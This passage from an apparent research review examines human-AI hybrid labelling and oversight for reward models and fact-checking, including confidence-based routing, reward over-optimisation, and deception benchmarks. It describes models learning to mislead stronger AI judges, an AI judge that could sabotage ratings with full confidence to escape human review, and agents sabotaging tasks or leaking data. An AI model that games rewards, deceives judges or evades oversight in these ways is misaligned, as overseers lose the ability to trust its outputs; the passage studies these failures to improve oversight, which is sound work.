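On HH-RLHF, 0.1% is about 160 pairs. A check of that size can catch a judge that gets the task broadly wrong, but is too small to reveal a narrower fault. Even if the judge labeled all 160 pairs correctly, its error rate could still be almost 2%. If GPT-4o were always wrong on a subject that makes up 1% of the pairs, the sample would contain one or two pairs on that subject.

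The rest of the method is unlikely to find such a fault, because it looks for labels that break a pattern, and a consistent error is itself a pattern. Suppose GPT-4o nearly always prefers long, reassuring answers to questions about medicines. The reward model learns that preference, so the wrong labels get large positive differences and fall before the elbow. In the few cases where GPT-4o correctly picks a short answer that sends the user to a pharmacist, the difference is negative, and the method may reverse the correct label without showing it to anyone.

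### Gold and silver labels at Skywork

The Skywork project, described in *Human-AI Curation Synergy* (Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026), used real reviewers. They verified the gold labels, and language models assigned the silver labels after seeing similar gold examples.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, they then fetched similar unverified pairs for the language models to label. The number they fetched depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. It was 8 if p was 0.5 or lower, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher. For example, they fetched four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.95.

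Unlike a confidence threshold, this search can respond to confident errors. If the reward model gives the human choice a probability of only 1%, it strongly favours the wrong answer, and the mismatch with the gold label triggers the full search. This works only if people have already labelled a similar pair.

They were unlikely to have done so for contested questions. Annotators gave priority to pairs that a language model had classed as objective and uncontroversial, and the team discarded pairs when annotators could not tell which answer was better. A language model wrote guidelines for judging each pair. People could edit these guidelines but had to judge by them instead of by their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

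In the second stage, which ran without annotators, the pipeline kept any published label to which the best reward model from the first stage gave a probability above 50%. This is a very low threshold, since the model only has to favor the same response as the label. Language models guided by gold examples decided the other pairs. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone and used it to filter the pool. A published label passed only if it matched that model and also matched the language models, the best first-stage reward model, or both. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained after filtering.

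Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That pace would yield roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues say that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would be at most 1.9% of the dataset.

### What the human labels added

These few labels made a large difference to the reward models' average score on several public tests. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

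After eight rounds, reward models trained with human guidance scored 79.0, compared with 74.2 when only language models and a reward model filtered the data. The gap widened when the team also reversed the labels on rejected pairs and put those pairs back into the data, with the guided version scoring 83.0 and the unguided one 74.5. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely changed the score, so more data did not make up for missing guidance.

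Another experiment varied how the annotators worked, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had the AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, their labels raised it by 1.1 points. Labels made under the full protocol, which let annotators use search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2 points. Most of the benefit of human labels in this project came from people working with tools, so a developer who pays for quick, unaided judgements should expect a much smaller gain.

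The team also had people audit a random sample of the automatic filter's labels. They agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two older Skywork reward models served as the filter, agreement was 71% and 60%. The reward model trained on human-verified pairs reached 84% and 88% by itself, so most of the improvement came from the human-verified data.

If the 86% agreement rate held across the dataset, about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels would conflict with a reviewer's verdict. Some of these conflicts would reflect ordinary disagreement between people. When annotators without AI tools relabelled pairs from the gold set, they matched the original label 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. The audit does not separate this disagreement from errors.

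### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge

RLTHF and Skywork both label a fixed collection of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and the pipeline has to compare them within minutes. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper from Georgia Tech and Amazon, introduced a routing rule for this setting.

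The reward model learned from 7,118 human-labelled pairs of answers. While the language model is being trained, it writes four answers to each prompt, which makes six pairs. For each pair, the reward model estimates the difference in quality and how unfamiliar the pair is relative to its own training data. If the pair is too unfamiliar, the router sends it to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower model that reasons before giving a verdict. An answer's reward is its average lead in quality over the other three.

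The router selects pairs with epistemic uncertainty, the kind a better-informed judge can reduce. The reward model still judges close calls between two familiar answers, since people might be split on those too. If DeepSeek-R1 cannot tell the answers apart, the system records a tie, whereas a hybrid pipeline might have sent the pair to a person.

On RM-Bench, a test in which attractive style can hide wrong content, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. A router that sent the 44.1% most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random gave 77.1%. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the better style, accuracy was 65.3% with the router and 78.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged everything. DeepSeek-R1 would have corrected a net 14% more of these hardest pairs, but the router didn't send them because the reward model's uncertainty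 was too low.

The benefit to the trained model was less clear. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model's win rate was 28.1% without routing, 28.5% with random routing and 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of the pairs. The margin of error was about two points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

People did little here beyond supplying the original labels. To replace DeepSeek-R1, they would have had to judge 21,363 pairs in the middle of a training run, which would take seven to eleven weeks at the pace of the Skywork annotators. Xu, Lu and colleagues mention human review only as a future option, in which annotators would label the most uncertain pairs and so add the model's newer answers to the reward model's training data. This would suit the pace of human work better because people could label between training runs, but they would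 still see only the pairs that the reward model found unfamiliar.

### Choosing questions by disagreement in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the papers that established RLHF, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already tried to collect human labels where models were unsure. They trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long. They used three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the reward models' predictions varied most.

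Christiano and colleagues then compared this rule with picking pairs at random and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. The comparison used simulated labels computed from the true score, so tired or confused reviewers cannot explain the result. One possible reason is that the reward models can disagree about unusual clips that teach them little about common ones. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be. Lail's method later attempted this by measuring what one more label would reveal.

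The experiments also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training, which gave poor and sometimes bizarre results. In the table-tennis game Pong, some AI players learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. The early labels covered only the kinds of play seen from an untrained player, and the reward model captured only part of the true goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

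### How training seeks out confident errors

A language model trained on a fixed set of labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that before training, a chatbot gives a reassuring but wrong answer to a question about medicines 2% of the time, and a correct one otherwise. Suppose also that the reward model scores the wrong answer 2 points higher. Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. The best model under this rule multiplies the original odds of the wrong answer by

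e^(score lead / β).

With β = 0.5, the odds rise about 55-fold and the chatbot gives the wrong answer 53% of the time. This rises to 98% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.25. The reward model is the same throughout. Its mistake hardly affected its measured accuracy at the start because the chatbot rarely wrote such answers. Training then made them common.

A routing rule based on confidence does not send a case to a person if the judge has high confidence in the wrong answer. The number of deferred items may even fall as the chatbot learns to write answers that the judge approves with high confidence. Once all the answers to a question contain the same error, comparing them cannot correct it.

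Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a model too heavily for an imperfect reward model's score eventually lowers its score under a more reliable one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the model being trained exploited this until the run collapsed.

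Detailed rubrics do not remove the problem. In an experiment on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score that the model was trained to raise climbed to 72%, while a more trustworthy score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600.

A stronger AI judge may not detect the decline either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with judges that reason before deciding produced better models than training with judges that do not. But after enough training against the reasoning judges, a small Llama model also learned to mislead much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites similar work in which a model learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and the effect carried over to judges from other model families. Such answers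 could pass every stage of a pipeline that escalates from one AI judge to another.

Only some labelling errors have this effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classes reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on where they push the model. For instance, scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning by steering the model away from it. Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can therefore produce very different models. The 14% of kept Skywork labels that reviewers disputed might do little damage if the errors are scattered, but a lot if they all favour one kind of answer.

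Developers need human verdicts on the answers a model writes during training. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise concludes that they should test a reward model on those answers, since accuracy on a fixed set does not carry over to them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

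Neither RLTHF nor Skywork collected labels of this kind. Liu and colleagues used one of their new reward models to train a Llama model, which averaged 40.9 across four chatbot tests, compared with 34.4 for one trained with an older, larger Skywork reward model. But those tests mostly rely on AI judges too, and the project's reviewers had labelled pairs from public datasets that had been written before that training began.

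## A fact-checking experiment in which people took the AI's uncertain cases

In most of the experiments described so far, the items an AI judge was unsure about went to a stronger AI or to an imagined expert who was always right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from the Google DeepMind team that calls the approach "hybridization", gave such items to real people and compared the results with the verdicts of trained fact-checkers. The hybrid was right on 89.3% of items, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. It therefore achieved complementarity, but by only 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone.

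### The sentences and the AI fact-checker

The task was to decide whether a single sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) said the team chose fact-checking because false claims are a real safety problem in current chatbots, people already find them hard to check, and a claim's truth is arguably more objective than a preference between two answers. This choice made verdicts easier to score, but it also means the experiment covers uncertain items and not contested ones.

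The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, when it was still called Bard. In the paper's made-up but typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the chatbot mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, then adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The reviewer has to check that last sentence. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers scored everyone else against their majority verdict, called the gold label. The researchers discarded any sentence that even one of the three thought had nothing to check.

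The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by skilled people. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web for each one, picked out exact quotes as evidence, and explained whether each claim was accurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims did.

To measure confidence, Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted results, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. They took the more common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of remaining runs that gave it as the confidence. If 20 runs return "accurate" and 13 return "inaccurate", the confidence is 20/33, or 0.61.

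This method measures how consistently the model reaches the same verdict. It worked fairly well here, but if a misleading web page leads the model to the same wrong conclusion in every run, the confidence is still 1.

### What people added

The team recruited reviewers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. After a short tutorial and a quiz, reviewers researched each sentence online and chose a verdict. "Unsupported" and "Disputed" counted as judging the sentence inaccurate, and "Can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer.

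In the first wave, people rated all 1,918 sentences without help from the AI, an average of 5.3 times each. The team recruited for 800 hours of work, or a little under five minutes per rating. Because people had rated every sentence, the researchers could later calculate how accurate the hybrid would have been at any confidence threshold. The hybrid was most accurate at a threshold of around 0.62, which would have sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people.

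| | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Deferred | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Accepted (calculated from the other rows) | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

An appendix to the paper gives the human majority's accuracy on all sentences as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. That would raise the majority's calculated accuracy on accepted sentences to 87.0%, still below the AI's.

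Both people and the AI were less accurate on the deferred sentences than on the rest, but the AI's accuracy dropped much more, which is why the hybrid worked. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, so by the formula for a hybrid's gain, overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. People were right on about 200 of the 280 deferred sentences and the AI on about 170, so the review corrected a net total of about 30 labels. At the first wave's pace, each net correction took almost four hours of paid work.

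The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test assumes the threshold was fixed in advance. The researchers picked 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the hybrid's accuracy, and they name this as a key limitation. A threshold chosen that way tends to do slightly worse on new data. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that the experiment covered only one kind of task. Their own hybrid gained just 0.4 points across a wider range of tasks.

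According to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the modest advantage over AI alone discouraged some members of the team. Jain thought they had only begun to explore the approach, and later left to co-found a nonprofit that is building hybrid judges.

### The errors among accepted sentences

The reported accuracy rates also show where the remaining errors were. The counts below are calculated from those rates, not taken from the paper.

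The AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences (about 236) and 39.5% of the deferred ones (about 111), which leaves about 125 wrong verdicts among the 1,638 accepted sentences. The routing rule did much better than chance, since the 15% of sentences it deferred contained 47% of the errors. But even if reviewers had judged every deferred sentence correctly, the hybrid's accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. The reviewers got about 80 deferred sentences wrong, so the final labels contained about 205 errors, about 60% of them on sentences accepted without human review.

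The AI probably had low confidence in some of the 125 errors that were accepted. The threshold was low, so the AI's verdict stood on about 330 sentences where its confidence was only between 0.62 and 0.75. Deferring those sentences too would have more than doubled the human work and made the labels worse. The hybrid beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74, so on the extra sentences people would have introduced enough more errors than they corrected to cancel out the whole gain. To improve on the AI there, these reviewers would have needed more skill as well as access to more sentences.

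The same lack of skill would undermine a random audit. The Prolific reviewers' majority verdict was wrong on at least 210 accepted sentences, compared with 125 for the AI, so most of the AI errors they seemed to find could have been their own mistakes. A developer would do better to spend the money on a few checks by trained people.

### Nine ways to help a reviewer

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI's fact-check could help people judge the sentences the AI was unsure about. The fact-check could easily have made people less accurate, since they were more accurate than the AI on those sentences.

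They ran ten experiments, one without help and nine with different kinds of help, and recruited for 256 hours of work in each. Nobody took part in more than one. A complete fact-check contained these parts:

- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the quotes the AI had selected as most relevant
- reasoning about each claim
- judgements on each claim and on the sentence as a whole
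- a confidence score, such as "low (65%)"

Eight groups saw different parts of this material. The ninth saw a debate without confidence scores, made up of two complete fact-checks, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was inaccurate.

Except in the debate, reviewers saw the fact-check that a reward model scored highest among those supporting the AI's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they could therefore be looking at the best-presented case for a false conclusion. The researchers warned reviewers repeatedly that the AI could make mistakes and that its summary and evidence could mislead.

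In the talk, Bridgers described how assistance can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse on exactly the items the AI gets wrong, so the average is not enough to judge this kind of help. The team calls this over-reliance, meaning that people follow the AI when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which people answer wrongly even after the AI gives them the right answer. The table shows how each kind of help affected accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences. Every group that saw evidence also saw the search results.

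| What reviewers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Evidence | Helped | No clear effect |
| Evidence and reasoning | Helped | No clear effect |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Helped | No clear effect |
| Judgement only | Helped | No clear effect |
| Judgement and confidence | Helped | Hurt |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | Helped | Hurt |
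| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | Helped | Hurt |
| Debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Individual reviewers without help were right on 67.3% of the deferred sentences. Those who saw search results and evidence, but none of the AI's conclusions, were right on 73.3%. None of the other eight kinds of help changed average accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

The group that saw evidence, reasoning and judgements illustrates the problem Bridgers described. Its average accuracy was 69.8%, slightly better than with no help. When the AI was right, these reviewers were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided reviewers. That 86% and the overall average imply that when the AI was wrong, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen a small improvement and missed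 that reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's errors.

The table separates harmful from harmless help more sharply than the results justify. Seeing the judgement with a confidence score had a statistically significant harmful effect (p = 0.042), but at least one kind of help in the "no clear effect" rows only just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off. The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger for the two groups that saw reasoning and judgements together.

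A cash bonus did not solve the problem. In a separate test, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Reviewers working without the AI's help did somewhat better with the bonus on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% correct, compared with 61.4% without a bonus). But among reviewers offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who had no help. This was somewhat surprising, because earlier research had found that paying for accuracy reduces over-reliance.

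### Why debate made little difference

Debate is a well-known proposal for overseeing advanced AI in which two AIs argue opposite sides, in the hope that each will expose the flaws in the other's case so that a person can pick the right answer. In this experiment, it seemed to keep people from relying too much on the AI. Reviewers who saw a single complete fact-check did worse when the AI was wrong, but those who saw two opposing ones did not.

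However, debate did not help reviewers when the AI was right either. Reviewers who read a debate averaged 64.9% accuracy, slightly below unaided reviewers, though the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the arguments because they had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition.

The test was also a weak version of debate, because the two sides did not reply to each other and the team had not trained its model to argue for an assigned position. The result is a reason to doubt that simply showing a reviewer two opposing AI fact-checks improves verdicts, but it is weak evidence about debates between AIs trained to debate.

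### How evidence helped

Showing only the evidence seems to be a good compromise, since reviewers see what the AI found but have to reach their own conclusion. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

Less than half of the benefit came from catching more of the AI's errors. The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 deferred sentences and wrong on about 111. Applying the reported accuracy rates to these counts gives the following estimate for a typical individual reviewer.

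| | Without help | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts corrected | 68 | 71 |
| Right AI verdicts overturned | 49 | 35 |
| Net corrections | 19 | 36 |

Evidence therefore prevented about 14 mistaken corrections and added about 3 good ones, though the increase in good corrections is well within random variation. The labels improved mainly because people made fewer mistaken corrections, and there is little sign that evidence helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

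The finding of no harm when the AI was wrong also may not hold in general. Jain and colleagues note that the AI's final verdict can be wrong even when the evidence it found is sound. A reviewer who reads a relevant quote could then notice that it contradicts the AI's conclusion, if that conclusion were on screen. But if the AI found only misleading pages, showing them could mislead the reviewer too. The experiment did not separate these two kinds of error.

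The benefit might also be partly luck. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, the chance that at least one would still produce a result this strong (p = 0.023) could be as high as one in five. In the bonus test, evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Every kind of help, including evidence, made reviewers slower, perhaps because they followed the links and read the sources. A developer who adds an AI assistant to speed up human review may find that careful reviewers take longer.

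All of these tests used sentences where the AI's confidence was low. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe showing people evidence without a verdict as promising, but want researchers to test it on cases where the AI is confident but wrong as well.

### From 89.3% to 91.3%, and back

To test how evidence would affect the hybrid's overall accuracy, the team collected more ratings, about 6.4 per sentence, from reviewers who saw the search results and evidence. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, which brought the hybrid's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first wave. About 43 errors remained among the deferred sentences, so roughly three quarters of all errors in the final labels were now in the accepted sentences.

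But the kind of help was not the only difference in this comparison. To find enough reviewers, the team had invited people from the earlier experiments, so many of them may have had practice. Each sentence also received more votes.

In a third wave, the researchers again invited everyone in the pool, but also collected new ratings from people without help, which made the comparison fairer. Individual unaided reviewers were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the deferred ones, up from 67.3% in the second. They were now as accurate without help as the earlier reviewers had been with evidence.

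| What the third-wave reviewers saw | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence made almost no difference for practised reviewers. Showing them the AI's complete output, including its confidence score, reduced their individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a significant drop. Without the confidence score, the drop was smaller and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

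The advantage of the hybrid over the AI alone held up better than the advantage of evidence. In the third wave, every group of reviewers, with or without help, was still more accurate than the AI on the deferred sentences. The sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same as before, so this confirms that people can do better on those sentences but doesn't show that 0.62 is a good threshold for new ones.

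Routing was also necessary, because when people rated everything, the AI's help improved their accuracy but never enough to match the AI. The team also tried varying the kind of help according to the AI's confidence, for example by showing only evidence for the least certain sentences and the full fact-check for somewhat more certain ones. This did no better than giving the same kind of help throughout.

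The value of an assistant depends on who is using it. A display that helps beginners can hinder people who have learned the task. A single trial at launch would not reveal this change, so developers would need to keep comparing assisted reviewers with unaided ones, using items with known answers. The experiment also suggests that practice may help at least as much as a better display. However, Jain and colleagues can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from practice, because the most willing or able reviewers may have been more likely to return.

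### The case for keeping people involved

The AI in this experiment was more accurate than people overall, and AI judges have improved greatly since. Jain and colleagues still expect human judgement to remain necessary, for reasons of ability, values and trust. The experiment supports only part of their argument about ability.

An AI judge that beats people on average can still do worse than they do on some kinds of item, as it did on the 280 deferred sentences. But this judge was built on a model from 2024, and a newer one might do better on those sentences or fail on different ones. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target and argue that researchers need methods they can repeat with each new generation of models. Repeating them will get harder as AI improves, because someone still has to supply gold labels that are more reliable than the AI's verdicts.

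They also suggest that people and AI together may be harder to fool than either alone, because a trick that works on an AI may not work on a person. This is a good argument for having both judge the same answer, but with a routing rule, only one of them judges each accepted answer. The team did not train a model on its hybrid labels, so it is unknown whether the extra 1.6 points of accuracy would have produced a more truthful chatbot, or whether the chatbot would have learned to exploit the kinds of errors that the AI let through, about 125 in all, and made them more often.

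Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values, because an AI system is aligned with those values only if it does what people actually want. Values also change, and an AI may be unable to work out what people would want in a completely new situation without asking them. An AI good enough at predicting people's considered views may make most of the asking unnecessary for familiar questions, but the only way to check its predictions is to compare them with what real people conclude.

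People can also be unreliable reviewers, even though they are the source of human values. In the first wave, individuals were wrong about a quarter of the time even on questions of fact, and moral questions may have no gold labels to check their verdicts against.

A serious reason to keep people in the process is that an advanced AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. People can do that too, but societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and guarding against those who abuse that trust. However, sending people the AI's uncertain cases gives little protection against sabotage. An AI judge set on approving a certain kind of false claim could do so in all 50 runs, with a confidence of 1, so those claims would not be sent to people. The risk of sabotage is therefore a reason for skilled people to audit cases at random.

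Jain and colleagues accept that the human role may move away from rating individual answers. People could instead write the rules that AI judges apply, train the judges and test them. Much of this already happened in their experiment. Skilled people wrote the fact-checks that the AI learned from, and their work affected its verdicts on all 1,918 sentences, while the reviewers from Prolific decided the labels of only 280.

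## A wider test across knowledge, reading and deception tasks

To test whether the fact-checking result holds for other kinds of task, Xu and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions from nine sources to 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the test questions, the hybrid was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for people alone. The hybrid beat the AI alone by four questions out of 952.

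The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a benefit like the one in the fact-checking experiment. They estimate that a study of this size would find a significant result only 5.4% of the time if the true benefit were 0.4 points, so the experiment cannot distinguish a gain that small from none.

### The questions and the routing rules

The collection had 1,886 questions, but Xu and colleagues left 300 short factual ones out of the routing tests because the AI got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and the other 60% to measure accuracy. Three to five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Participants could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

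GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, giving a confidence level each time. The researchers used the most common answer as the AI's answer and averaged the confidence levels from the runs that gave it. They then adjusted these averages to match how often the AI had been right at each confidence level, which cut the average calibration error from 18.2% to 7.7%.

The simplest routing rule used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Two variants added a condition on people's confidence. One required it to be above a second threshold, and the other required it to be at least as high as the AI's. All three rules scored 69.2% or 69.3%.

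| Test set | Task | People | AI alone | Best hybrid | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Look up facts online | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve puzzles and interpret humour | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
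| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spot a manipulative chatbot tutor | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot an AI agent's sabotage | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spot a chatbot defending false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

People beat the AI only on Hidden Agenda, by one transcript out of 60. They came fairly close to the AI's score on Web of Lies. On GPQA Diamond, the human score may be slightly too high, because the correct answer was always the first option and people chose that option more often than in other sets.

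Both people and the AI did badly on SHADE-Arena. About two thirds of its transcripts were labelled deceptive, so anyone who answered "suspicious" every time would have scored about 67%. The poor results are partly due to the labels. A transcript counted as deceptive only if the agent's sabotage succeeded, so a reviewer who noticed a failed attempt could be marked wrong. In a later study, Shi and colleagues found a SHADE-Arena transcript that was labelled as not deceptive even though the agent had leaked data.

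### The most that routing could gain

A perfect routing rule would pick the right answer whenever either people or the AI had it. Its accuracy is

AI accuracy + share of questions that only people got right.

The AI was right on 656 of the 952 questions, and people were right on 85 of the questions it got wrong, or 8.9% of all questions. Perfect routing would have scored 77.8%. The best rule tested had a net gain of four correct answers, about one twentieth of the possible 85. It used the human answer on nine of the 85, so it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

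Even 77.8% is too high a target, because the figure for perfect routing includes lucky guesses. On the three deception sets, where people answered yes or no, the AI was wrong on 49 transcripts and people were right on 28 of them. Coin tosses would have been right on about 24 or 25. The deception sets supplied a third of all the questions that only people got right, but much of that third could be lucky guesses, which no routing rule can predict.

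Lucky guesses were less likely on FACTS Search, where people typed their answers. They correctly answered 11 of the 24 questions the AI got wrong, which is better evidence that they had knowledge the AI lacked.

### Why confidence missed the questions people could answer

The table groups the test questions by who was right and gives the AI's average confidence, after calibration, for each group.

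| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI | 390 | 0.81 |
| AI only | 266 | 0.77 |
| People only | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong, so a low threshold defers many questions that reviewers cannot answer either. The hybrid kept the AI's answer on 76 of the 85 questions that only people got right, and the AI's average confidence on those 76 was 0.70, well above the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to defer most of the 85 would also defer many questions that only the AI got right. The best single threshold that Xu and colleagues could find using the test answers scored only 69.5%.

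Better calibration would not solve this. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which items to defer. Confidence was nearly as uninformative on the deception sets, where the researchers tried 39 ways of measuring it and all were about as good as chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Using any of them to decide which transcripts to send to people would have been little better than choosing at random.

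The researchers also read the questions on which people and the AI disagreed and found some patterns. On FACTS Search, people did better on questions that needed one search, such as one about the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced, while the AI did better on questions that required combining several facts. On Hidden Agenda, people noticed when a chatbot was trying to get a researcher's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links. These patterns suggested routing by subject instead of confidence, but the researchers found them after seeing the results and often from only a handful of cases.

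### Showing people two possible answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident, about a tenth of most sets. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions in this group, individuals were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with it, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The majority vote of people with help was right on 47 questions, and the AI was right on 46.

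About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right. On those, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They improved mainly by accepting correct answers, which a hybrid could have taken directly from the AI.

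Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions were, on average, no less accurate than people without help. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than in the fact-checking experiment.

The suggestions seemed most useful for long stories, where they pointed readers to the relevant passage. They could mislead people interpreting jokes or working through tedious logic puzzles, apparently because accepting a suggestion was easier than checking it. On some puzzles and science questions, people also missed a correct second suggestion, perhaps because they had settled on the first.

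### Splitting a question into parts

In the second method, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered them, and sent those with confidence below 0.8 to a person for help. It then combined all the answers into a final one. On average it wrote about nine smaller questions and sent a fifth of them to people.

The method worked best when a question was a chain of separate facts. On FACTS Search, nearly half of the smaller questions went to people, and the final answer was right on 11 of 20 questions, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the AI. On QuALITY, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, which was also the AI's usual score on the same questions. People received almost none of the smaller questions, so this result was mostly the AI's work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method got two of 11 questions right, while unaided people and the AI got none.

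On GPQA Diamond, it got one of 12 questions right, while unaided people got six. Many of these questions required expert knowledge and considering several constraints together. On some, the AI answered every part with high confidence, asked for no help, and reached the wrong conclusion.

On the deception sets, the method got all 17 transcripts wrong. In one, a chatbot tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the AI wrote 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and answered them all itself.

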